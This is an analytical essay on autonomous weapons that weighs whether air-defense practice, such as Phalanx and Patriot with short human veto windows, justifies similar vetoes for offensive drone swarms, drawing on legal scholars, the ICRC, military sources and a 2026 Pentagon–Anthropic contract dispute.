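Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish weapons that are always unlawful from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War couldn't reliably hit a military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was illegal, but firing them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. By the same reasoning, a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert with no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law may not impose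 stricter requirements on autonomous weapons than on weapons with human operators. A more recent legal defense, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), likewise faults critics for misunderstanding what distinction requires and for defining autonomous weapons too broadly.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) contains the clearest official extension beyond air defense. It considers a commander who switches on a weapon without knowing which specific targets it will engage. The first example is a system that automatically shoots down projectiles fired at a unit or vehicle. The commander can use it lawfully if the software reliably identifies projectiles and the risk to civilians isn't excessive. Rounds that self-destruct in flight, warnings to civilian aircraft and human monitoring help reduce that risk.

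The officials next discuss a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, then a hypothetical system that autonomously targets enemy forces entering an area. They suggest that this system could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might even count as an extra precaution. The paper thus applies the same legal test to shooting at shells and shooting at enemy forces. But the hypothetical system still defends an area, so it is some way short of a swarm sent to look for targets in enemy territory.

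The paper also discusses software that advises a person on targets. The officials say that whether a commander may rely on its assessment depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information is available and how quickly someone has to decide. If the software is often wrong, the context contradicts it and there is no hurry, it would be unreasonable to strike without seeking more information. They don't apply this test to weapons that fire by themselves, but it would be odd to demand less care in using those. So one law for all attacks can allow automatic fire at an incoming shell and forbid it at a parked truck.

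### Enemies that act at machine speed

Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to give up its practice of keeping a human in the loop, and gave three reasons. Remote piloting takes a lot of people, at least 55 for a single Predator drone by one estimate they cite. An enemy can jam or hack the link between the operator and the aircraft. And future combat may move too fast for human operators to keep up, which would leave a force without full autonomy always reacting to its enemy. They also expected large numbers of small, expendable machines to attack as a swarm.

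Only the last reason is about time. A shortage of operators is a reason to give each person more drones, and jamming is a reason to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact.

The speed argument is most convincing when the target is itself fighting at machine speed, such as an air defense battery that has detected the swarm and is shooting at it. The attackers' position then resembles that of the ship's crew, but it doesn't when the target is a parked truck whose crew hasn't noticed the drones.

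Anderson and colleagues add that speed can protect civilians, because a shorter time between identifying a target and hitting it leaves less chance that the target moves or that civilians come near. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit vehicles moving through a city full of civilians and could not stay overhead long enough to do so. The allies asked the United States for drones.

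The drones NATO got for Libya were remotely piloted Predators, which could get closer and loiter longer, according to the newspaper report the lawyers cite. Staying over the target gave the pilots more time to look, so Libya is better evidence for keeping drones over a target than for shortening human review.

Evidence of enemies operating at machine speed has grown since 2013, but much of it concerns defense. Defense One reported in 2025 that Lieutenant General Gainey was pushing for more automatic interception. He expected drone swarms attacking American forces to become large enough to overwhelm current defenses.

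Bolen wants the United States to use swarms offensively, but he hasn't concluded that speed makes human involvement impossible. His proposed swarm regiment has 1,012 drones and includes a command group of remotely piloted aircraft to keep a human in the loop. He may mean a person who can redirect the swarm rather than one who approves each strike.

### From permitted to acceptable

Even if every earlier claim holds, the conclusion is too broad. The precedents best support attacks made under the same conditions as air defense, where the target acts fast, sensors can recognize it reliably and few civilians are nearby. Attacks on warships in the open ocean, or on a radar guiding missiles at the swarm, might qualify. In such cases, it is hard to see why being offensive should by itself rule out a short veto window. But a strike on a country road would lack the conditions that made the same veto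 tolerable on a ship.

### When human approval makes results worse

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues that whether a weapon works better with a human in the loop is a matter of fact, and that sometimes the answer will be no. Her argument doesn't depend on how states have behaved. Her first example is a ship's self-defense system in autonomous mode, which has to respond faster than a person can. If the crew had to approve each shot, the ship would be less safe.

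She then extends the point to the DARPA program in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. She describes an operator who draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. But if hundreds of drones share information and change their behavior in real time, a person may not be able to understand what they are doing. She argues that if the drones turn out to work better alone, safety can't be the reason for keeping the human.

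She also doubts that an operator's approval always amounts to real control. Developers test these weapons together with their operators, and when weapon and operator make mistakes as a team, developers often change the screen or the training until operators accept the machine's correct answers. She imagines testers who distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. If the developers remove the misleading image, the testers agree with the machine more often and are right more often, but it is less clear that they are controlling anything.

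Davidovic argues that human judgment can come earlier, as when an Aegis commander chooses settings in advance for different kinds of threats, with more autonomy for some than for others. She sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and defining a class of targets within a set area, if the information is equally good.

American officials have made a similar argument. In the 2018 paper that named Phalanx and Patriot, the United States said that an operator who reflexively approves the weapon's recommendations exercises little or no judgment. It also cited an Air Force system that takes control of a jet about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The officials concluded from Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft that failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. That conclusion defends the machine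 by faulting its human supervisors, on whom a veto depends.

In air defense, a few seconds' delay can lead to the loss of a ship, but in a drone strike over a road it may save a civilian whom the software mistook for a soldier. Anyone who says "works better" therefore has to specify which errors count, and Davidovic gives no test results for the drones.

Her argument also gives weak support to a short veto window. Someone too slow to approve a shot is usually too slow to veto it, so if she is right, it makes more sense to rely on limits set beforehand, and a few seconds to object add little. People who cite her in support of a veto would have to explain its purpose.

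Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, share some of the same worries but reach a different recommendation. Writing for a NATO-accredited air power center, they warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer and ignore information that contradicts it. They prefer requiring the operator's consent to giving the operator a veto, except when there is almost no time, because having to act keeps the operator engaged. Their rule would leave Phalanx on automatic and require approval for most drone strikes. They report no experiment comparing consent with a veto.

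An operator's consent isn't enough by itself. Mako and Al-Thani report that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. That supports Davidovic's point about illusory control and suggests that the remedy might be fewer targets per operator and more time for each.

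### Missile defense in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, missile defense became a test case in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both confirm that they discussed missile defense, but they disagree about what Anthropic said. Albergotti (2026) reported on the exchange for the news site Semafor in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael asked whether, if Claude could help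 stop them, the company would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense. A defense official gave a similar account in a Washington Post story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), but in that account the missile was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. Anthropic denied that version too.

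Michael's public account supports the company on one point. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said on a podcast in March that Anthropic had offered one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. Pirate Wires also reports that he described the company as open to automated missile defense. He objected to working by exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

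His examples rely on features that make defense a special case. He described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking object. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He also mentioned a drone swarm, but his remarks don't make clear whether it was attacking American forces or belonged to them. He said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, which could treat a missile interception and a swarm strike quite differently.

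Michael's case for "all lawful use" doesn't depend on the analogy with air defense, since it is mainly about who decides what the military may do with the technology. He says Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted those terms. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defense work, and the company said it would sue.

Anthropic was willing to accept automation in missile defense but not in weapons generally. Amodei's stated reason was that frontier AI is "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). This is an objection to the current technology rather than to autonomous attack itself, so it would weaken if the models became reliable enough.

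## The case that the precedents stop at defense against incoming threats

Better AI models could remove Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons. Others accept the ship's automatic gun but reject a ten-second veto on drone strikes for reasons that better software wouldn't remove. They think crews accept a veto of only a few seconds because an incoming missile leaves them no better option. They disagree about what else makes so short a veto acceptable in defense, and so about which attacks, if any, it would be acceptable for.

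### Human selection as the default

The most detailed model comes from *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), by Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a professor of the philosophy of science and technology. They begin with the purposes of human control. They argue that a person has to catch errors that the weapon's own safeguards miss, be answerable if a strike amounts to a war crime, and make any decision that could kill someone, because a machine isn't a moral agent.

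Their point about errors doesn't depend on humans being more accurate overall, because a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average could still make mistakes that no soldier would make. Researchers have made image-recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Davidovic could reply that if a supervisor catches such mistakes, tests of the weapon and supervisor together will show it. But testers can count only the mistakes their tests provoke, and an enemy will look for others.

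The argument about responsibility rests on criminal law, which generally requires intent or knowledge for a war crime conviction. If the weapon chose the target and made an error nobody expected, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each truthfully say they didn't know it would happen. Better accuracy would make such cases rarer but would not make anyone answerable for them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini took Sharkey's five levels, changed them slightly, and set out where each would be acceptable:

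| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Against targets that people already chose in planning, or against people and crewed targets where no civilians are present, such as on the high seas or in a desert |
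| L4 | Software selects and engages while a person can override it | Only for weapons that do nothing but defend, and only against objects |
| L5 | Software attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the time and area are so tight that each targeting decision traces back to a person |

Their L4 drops Sharkey's mention of restricted time, so it sets no limit on how short the veto window can be.

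Under the proposal, L1 and L2 are the default for every weapon. A state could use a lower level of human control only if states had agreed on an exception for that weapon and that use. Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. The proposal's examples of such weapons are Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS, when crews use them to defend against incoming shells and missiles.

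The restriction to objects would rule out some uses of existing air defenses. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 version of the model, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, required only that the weapon's functions be "exclusively defensive". By 2021 they had added that it must defend against materiel, and they class crewed vehicles with human targets. Patriot on automatic would meet that condition against a ballistic missile but not against a piloted aircraft. The model would therefore rule out part of what the U.S. Army's 1987 manual recommended.

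### What the default would mean for a swarm

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming, loitering and learned decision-making as reasons to move up to L1 or L2, because they make a weapon harder to predict. A swarm looking for trucks along a road would therefore need a person to pick each target, or at least to choose from a list the software offers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss guided missiles that a person fires as a salvo at a particular line of tanks. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile seems to choose its own target, but they count the salvo as L1 because the person has already chosen the whole line. By the same reasoning, a swarm could divide a convoy among its drones without a pilot for each drone or a veto window, provided a person had identified that convoy. They reject having a person draw a box on a map and leave the weapon to find a target in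 it.

They cite the British missile Brimstone as evidence that militaries share this unease. An early version could only search for targets by itself, inside an area its user had set. The Royal Air Force found this incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. So a military that already had an autonomous attack weapon preferred to have a person choose the target. But the war in Afghanistan was fought among civilians, and the same air force might have accepted the older missile against tank columns in open country.

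The default also bears on Schmitt and Thurnher's argument about machine speed. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision alone won't stop offensive weapons from getting faster, until the supervisor has only "the illusion of meaningful human control". Requiring human selection in attack, with an exception for some defensive weapons, would tie the pace of attacks to human reaction times. It would also reduce the risk that opposing autonomous weapons set each other off and start an unintended conflict.

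This works only if both sides accept the rule. An army that waits for approval while its enemy doesn't could lose engagements it would otherwise win, which is one reason Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty. But under their default an unlisted weapon gets no exception, so even Phalanx on automatic would be in breach until states agree on a list. They accept a strict default because it would stop a government from announcing its own exception. The Pentagon's directive contains a similar defensive exception, but senior officials can waive its limits.

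### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar place from the law of armed conflict. It has called since 2021 for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects users can't adequately understand and predict, and those that target people. It would restrict all others. As ICRC (2022) words the proposal, the restrictions would include:

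- Limits on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature.
- Limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and at what scale, so that a human can exercise judgment about a specific attack.
- Limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Requirements for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

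The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains the reasoning. Whoever switches on such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where, or when. Because the law still requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful, that person must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. They can do so only if very little is likely to change during that time.

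A missile flying at a ship is a military target when the crew switches on the gun and still will be when the gun fires. The status of a tank or a warship is nearly as stable, but a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC's lawyers add that a weapon set to target utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If a commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set off the weapon, they say, switching it on would be an indiscriminate attack, even if it was meant for troop carriers.

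This reasoning makes the veto window less important than it first seems. On the ICRC's reading, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, so the legal judgment has to come before any countdown starts, and a supervisor's veto is an additional safeguard. Lengthening the window from ten seconds to sixty would help the supervisor notice a mistake, but it couldn't make up for a commander's decision to send the swarm to a busy road without knowing what would be there. The ICRC asks for "timely" intervention but gives no minimum length, so treaty negotiators would have to decide whether two seconds can be timely.

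The ICRC is especially doubtful about swarms. Drones that interact in complex ways may behave as a group in ways that can be predicted only as probabilities. Its lawyers conclude that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of such a swarm well enough to direct it, and that any use of such a swarm that relies on machine learning would probably be unlawful. This seems too sweeping to apply to every swarm, since one that follows fixed rules for dividing the targets in a convoy among its drones is much easier to predict than one that learns where to search. But the proponents of a short veto on searching swarms mostly have the less predictable kind in mind.

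The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes its proposed limits as in line with current military practice. Militaries mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervising in real time. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. If that is what states accepted, then citing Phalanx to support a short veto window for strikes on a road leaves out the conditions under which they accepted it.

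The ICRC doesn't regard current practice as good enough everywhere, though. It counts mines as autonomous weapons too, and armies used them with far fewer restrictions and did great harm to civilians. Anyone who argues from the long use of autonomous weapons has to explain why the relevant example is Phalanx rather than mines.

### Sharkey's objection to the veto itself

Sharkey shares many of these worries but makes no exception for defense. He calls level 4 unacceptable whatever the weapon. His reason is that a short time to veto leaves no time for doubt.

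He attributes confident stories built on too little evidence to fast, automatic thinking, which also favors whatever the computer has suggested. Slower, deliberate thinking could correct the mistake, but stress and time pressure easily disrupt it. An operator with ten seconds is therefore likely to see in the video what the software has already reported.

Sharkey also says that a veto of any length undermines the legal presumption of civilian status. Additional Protocol I requires soldiers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is a civilian object. Under a veto rule, an operator who is in doubt and does nothing allows the strike. An operator could honor the presumption by vetoing whenever in doubt, but that requires noticing the doubt in time.

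The legal point applies much less to a gun that shoots at shells, since nobody presumes a mortar shell to be a civilian object. Sharkey does not use that difference to exempt air defense, and his example of what a fast veto leads to is Patriot's shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003. People who want the precedent to stop at defense can use his arguments against a veto in attack, but they need other arguments for accepting one on a ship.

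Sharkey is also stricter about consent than Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would allow level 3 against a warship on the high seas. He rejects level 3, citing an experiment by Mary Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. If he is right, replacing a veto with a consent button would not solve the problem unless the operator also gets time and information.

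### Why supervised defense is a special case

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive on autonomy, gives more practical reasons for the exception. He describes supervised automatic defenses as necessary when attacks could be too fast or too numerous for people to handle each one.

In a 2015 working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Horowitz and Scharre examined the idea of meaningful human control, a phrase that supporters of a ban had coined. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the paper when they warn that a uniform rule could outlaw weapons, such as Phalanx, whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

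The crew's location strengthens the exception. Sailors live on the ship that the gun defends, so they know what else is in the air nearby, and they can go and cut the gun's power if the console fails. They are also in danger if it doesn't fire. A swarm's operator may be a hundred kilometers away, relying only on the drones' cameras and a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. These differences depend on the operator's situation rather than on whether the weapon is defensive. A remote operator defending an empty warehouse would lack most of the sailors' advantages, while a tank crew attacking with an automatic gun on its own turret would have several of them.

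### The argument from necessity

Most of these positions rest on an argument from necessity. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to stating it in a footnote to their 2019 paper, where they concede that some sudden attacks require a split-second response, which is "incompatible with human reaction times". They suggest a special regime for such defenses, with screens that use color to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

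The argument starts from the claim that a person should have time to judge a target before a weapon attacks it. A ship's crew under missile attack can't have that time. Their only choices are to accept a few seconds for a veto or to let the missile hit, and nobody would blame them for accepting the short window. But a window that short is still not a good way to supervise a weapon, and it is excusable only when there is no time for a longer one.

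Emergency medicine has a similar rule. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would kill the patient. Ten thousand such operations wouldn't show that surgeons can skip consent when they could safely wait an hour for the patient to wake. In the same way, forty years of Phalanx crews accepting a two-second veto is weak evidence that a ten-second countdown is acceptable for an attacker who could have allowed two minutes.

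The argument depends on the idea that a very short veto is a defect that needs justifying. Davidovic would dispute that in cases where the machine performs better alone. If crews trust Phalanx because its radar is very good at recognizing missiles, then the reason for accepting it is reliability, and a drone that recognized trucks equally well might be just as acceptable. Someone who relies on necessity must reply either that a person's judgment has value beyond accuracy, as Amoroso and Tamburrini argue by appealing to responsibility and moral agency, or that the drone's software won't be as good. The second reply is easier to defend today, but better software could make it false.

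The argument from necessity also assumes that air defense crews had no more time, which is often untrue of Patriot crews facing high-flying aircraft. An army that sets Patriot's override time to zero against such aircraft has chosen a short window without being forced to. If only necessity justifies a short window, that practice is unjustified, and so is a ten-second window for vetoing a strike on a parked truck.

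The argument also assumes that the excuse for relying on a veto depends on what is at stake as well as on how little time there is. Giving a defending crew only a few seconds to veto is excusable because waiting could kill them. If a drone waits and loses its chance at a truck, the attacker has lost an opportunity, and the truck may or may not matter later. Attackers are nearly always short of time in this weaker sense. If every missed opportunity counted as necessity, the argument would permit everything its proponents want to prevent, so they need a threshold, such as an imminent threat to someone's life.

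Under this argument, a short veto window is acceptable in an attack when circumstances impose the time limit and the stakes are high enough. Suppose a swarm is escorting a helicopter full of soldiers on a raid, and an enemy battery launches a missile at the helicopter. A drone that can hit the missile has seconds to do so. The raid is an attack, but the drone is in the same position as the ship's gun, and it would be strange to excuse one and not the other. If the same swarm then comes across a parked truck, the excuse no longer applies. The swarm would therefore have to be programmed to vary the veto window by target within a single mission.

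A commander who sends drones into range of an air defense battery knowingly puts them where there will be little time to decide, and people can't usually use an emergency they created as an excuse. But a captain who sails into a hostile strait makes a similar choice, and few would object to the ship using its automatic gun. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the commander could have gained time without giving up much, for example by having a person choose the targets before launch.

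### If the line between defense and attack is blurred

Critics object that nobody can say where defense ends. Lundgren and Wood observe that the same drone can guard a base and later attack one. Militaries also describe strikes on launchers and airfields as defensive, since a destroyed launcher can't fire. The law of targeting covers defense and offense alike, so it doesn't define the boundary.

"Defense against incoming threats" is narrower than "defense". A shell in flight toward a base is an incoming threat, but a truck parked thirty kilometers away isn't, even in a defensive war. Phalanx's computer already applies a similar test to the objects it tracks. Some cases will still be hard, such as a mobile launcher about to fire, but the rule can settle most others.

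The rest of the answer depends on how heavily each position relies on the word "defensive". Amoroso and Tamburrini's model relies on it most, because a veto is enough only for weapons with solely defensive functions. A drone built for both attack and defense would apparently fail that test even while guarding a base. They limit how far the word can be stretched by requiring states to agree on each exception, but that agreement would have to come from talks that have moved slowly. A UN review conference is due in November 2026.

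The ICRC's limits concern targets, places, duration and supervision, so they don't depend on a line between defense and offense. A swarm hunting tanks in an empty desert, for an hour and under a human veto, could fall within those limits if its behavior was predictable enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each attack on those tanks, since tanks have crews, and their suspicion of swarms might lead them to require that a person also select the targets. They see the crucial difference as one of defaults, since the ICRC would allow supervised autonomy against objects, while they would forbid any autonomy that states haven't expressly agreed to.

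Scharre's reasons and the argument from necessity also depend on conditions, so a blurred line does little to weaken them. But these condition-based arguments could lead to different conclusions about the desert tanks. If the tanks are stationary and haven't noticed the drones, the attacker has time to ask a person for approval, so necessity doesn't justify relying on a veto, even with no civilians within fifty kilometers. The ICRC's limits would still allow the strike under a veto, because they are meant to protect civilians and keep the weapon's effects foreseeable, and a short veto window over an empty desert need not threaten either.

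## The case that air defense is a warning for any short veto window

Under both the argument from necessity and the ICRC's limits, the ship's automatic gun is acceptable. Bode and Watts trust it less because they think air defense operators have so little real control that the practice is a poor standard even for defense. In their view, a state that copied it for drone swarms would copy that lack of control too. Hawley reaches a similar judgment from inside the U.S. Army, although he still wants the Army to have such weapons.

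### Twenty-eight weapons

Bode and Watts, who study international relations and favor a treaty on autonomous weapons, examined whether the human role in air defense had shrunk over time. They gathered public information on 28 weapons that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles like Phalanx, eleven protect a wider area, as Patriot does, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The weapons come from all the leading developers and date from the 1970s onward. Bode and Watts deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic, and the weapon families that had shot down three airliners.

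Each entry covers who makes the weapon, who uses it, how upgrades changed it and which tasks its software performs. No public measure of human control exists, so the entries use two stand-ins: the seconds a weapon needs from detection to firing in automatic mode, and the number of targets it can handle at once. Russia's S-400 reportedly takes 9 or 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets. An operator who tried to review all 36 in ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each.

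Both numbers describe the machine, not its crew. Much of the information came from manufacturers and defense ministries, which may have reasons to overstate or understate what a weapon does, and Bode and Watts call their entries more indicative than definite. Two years later, Watts went further in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry. He wrote that open sources generally can't settle whether a weapon counts as autonomous, because outsiders can't verify the operator's role in authorizing a strike. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that automation spread and grew, but weak evidence about what operators do. To study operators, Bode and Watts rely on five shootdowns, of three airliners and two allied jets.

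### From control to supervision

Bode and Watts describe a gradual change, made through successive software updates. Operators who once tracked aircraft by hand now watch a screen while software tracks and sorts the aircraft. For hours they have almost nothing to do, and then they have seconds to make a hard judgment. They are also out of practice, and they may not know why the software has labeled a track hostile. Bode and Watts call this role both minimal and "impossibly complex".

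They say control has become "meaningless" in two senses. It lacks significance because engagements are too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate, even with a working button and the authority to press it. It has also come to mean less over time, because each upgrade shifted a little more control to the machine.

An air defense crew today might decide less than one did in 1980 and still decide enough. The trend toward less human control also isn't uniform. American C-RAM crews kept a human release that the gun's design didn't require, and the Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot units after 2003.

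For control to mean something, Bode and Watts say operators need three things:

- An understanding of how the weapon picks targets, including its known weaknesses.
- Enough knowledge of the situation around the target.
- The ability to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it by default.

Operators must also be able to abort the attack, but they can't question the machine without information from a source other than the weapon. Bode and Watts want a treaty to make these conditions "hard boundaries" for new weapons.

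Bode and Watts therefore disagree with people who accept air defense because of the limits around it. In the 2020 statement that mentioned a human override, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also said that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", partly because they shoot at munitions in fairly controlled settings. Bode and Watts agree that limits on targets and places matter, but they consider the operator's interaction with the machine decisive, and they cite the shootdowns as evidence that the limits can fail.

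The shootdowns support only part of that conclusion. All five happened in airspace that civilian or allied aircraft were using, so they are evidence that a veto is a poor substitute for airspace clear of such aircraft. They provide little evidence about a gun firing over open sea, and none involved Phalanx.

### An unreasonable demand

Hawley's explanation is more about attention than about how few seconds operators have. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to get soldiers to be vigilant at the right time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

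Drawing on research on automation as well as on Patriot, Hawley argues that nobody should count on a human monitor to catch a system's rare errors in time. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and after a long run of correct results they tend to stop checking. When something odd happens, they notice it later than someone who had been running the system by hand, and they take longer to work out what is going on. Simulators help, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they most need to step in.

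He concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, one crew can be on the loop while another, using the same Patriot battery in the same mode, is effectively out of it, so a label attached to the weapon can't capture the difference.

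Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 that warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. By his own account, a specialist from the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns told him privately that the paper "predicted everything that happened". He also says that his field is very good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when they will make them, or how many.

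His thesis suggests that lengthening the veto window would do little to make the veto effective. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide, six times as long as a ten-second countdown. But the ministry also said that crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and a minute is of little use to operators trained that way.

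### How a practice becomes a standard

Bode and Watts make the larger claim that air defense has lowered expectations of human control in general. They define a norm as a shared sense of what is appropriate that guides behavior, even if it isn't universal or written down.

Some 89 states operate air defense weapons, many of which have an automatic mode. As navies and armies buy weapons with this mode and train crews on them, having a person watch a screen with a few seconds to object becomes normal practice.

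Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but mostly about future technology, so few of them have examined what operators of existing weapons can do. Scrutiny comes after a disaster, and then officials tend to blame human error. Militaries have made some improvements. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the U.S. Navy spent seven years on research that led to better displays. Bode and Watts argue that such fixes don't address whether the automation was appropriate in the first place.

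After enough years without that debate, people come to regard the arrangement as adequate, and they keep using the language of control even as it comes to mean less. Hawley says the American requirement of "positive human control" has never had a clear definition, and that officials treat it as met even if there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Campaign's 2020 statement is perhaps better evidence, because the Campaign wants to outlaw autonomous weapons and had still accepted the same arrangement.

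Someone then cites the practice as a precedent elsewhere. Watts notes that in 2020 the American delegation told the UN talks there was "substantial State practice" of using autonomous functions in weapons.

The weak step in this argument is inferring acceptance from repeated practice. A navy that leaves its gun on automatic may think this is appropriate, or it may think this is regrettable but unavoidable, as the argument from necessity holds. Navies with either belief act the same way, so their behavior alone can't show which belief is more common. But this distinction may be lost when the practice is used as precedent, because a diplomat can cite forty years of it without mentioning the regret.

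### From air defense to loitering munitions

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to offensive strikes. She argues that most governments now endorse human control or oversight, in varying terms, but haven't agreed on how much is enough. Meanwhile, military practice is setting the standard without anyone having intended it.

Bode's main new case is loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries use. Most manufacturers say that a person approves or supervises each strike, yet most of the weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the weapon to attack without an operator, STM said that an operator fully performs its missions. Bode suspects that any side in a war with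 this ability, even if it is latent, will eventually use it.

Loitering munitions also weaken control, but differently from air defense. The anti-personnel models she examined can stay up for 15 minutes to six hours and fly 5 to 50 kilometers. The ICRC's worry about change applies because the scene may be different by the time the weapon strikes. The operator may have plenty of time and still know too little about the target. She sees a similar loss of control in software that helps commanders choose targets, where a person still decides but the software does part of the analysis.

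A late veto can help when conditions change after a strike is approved. Watts describes the American Switchblade 300, whose maker says that operators must approve each strike and can still call it off if, for example, a civilian walks into the area. In this case, the veto adds to the operator's consent instead of replacing it.

Bode shows that reduced human control appeared in air defense first and in loitering munitions later. That order fits her account of a spreading norm, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that designers of both weapons responded to similar pressures, such as speed or radio jamming. If the simpler explanation is right, tightening the rules for air defense would do little to restrain attack drones.

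### What the critics of this view can say

The five shootdowns that Bode and Watts examine can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They chose prominent, well-documented cases, and they don't count the engagements that went well or the bad shots that an operator stopped, which would rarely make the news. At most, the two Patriot cases bear directly on whether a supervisor can stop a machine in time. In one of the three airliner cases the ship's captain decided to fire, and in the other two Bode and Watts can't establish which mode the crew was using.

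They could answer that their claim is about what operators are able to do, and that an operator who can't question the machine lacks control even on quiet days. That is fair, but if operators lack control and accidents are still rare, the machine is doing well by itself, and how much the missing control matters depends on how much harm the rare mistakes do.

Defenders of these weapons also say that they save lives. Hawley, who accepts automatic fire against ballistic missiles, warns that operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed when many arrive at once. How many lives the weapons save is uncertain. By official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a report commissioned by a House committee put the figure below 9 percent. Like Davidovic's argument, this argument supports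 automation, not the veto. But it counts against applying Bode and Watts's conditions strictly to existing guns, since that could mean switching off automatic fire against the fastest missiles.

Better training and design might make the veto more effective. The Army improved its use of Patriot after 2003 by accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight of engagement decisions and teaching crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks as organizations that stay reliable under difficult conditions. A new infrared camera on the French Crotale air defense system lets operators check the radar by seeing whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

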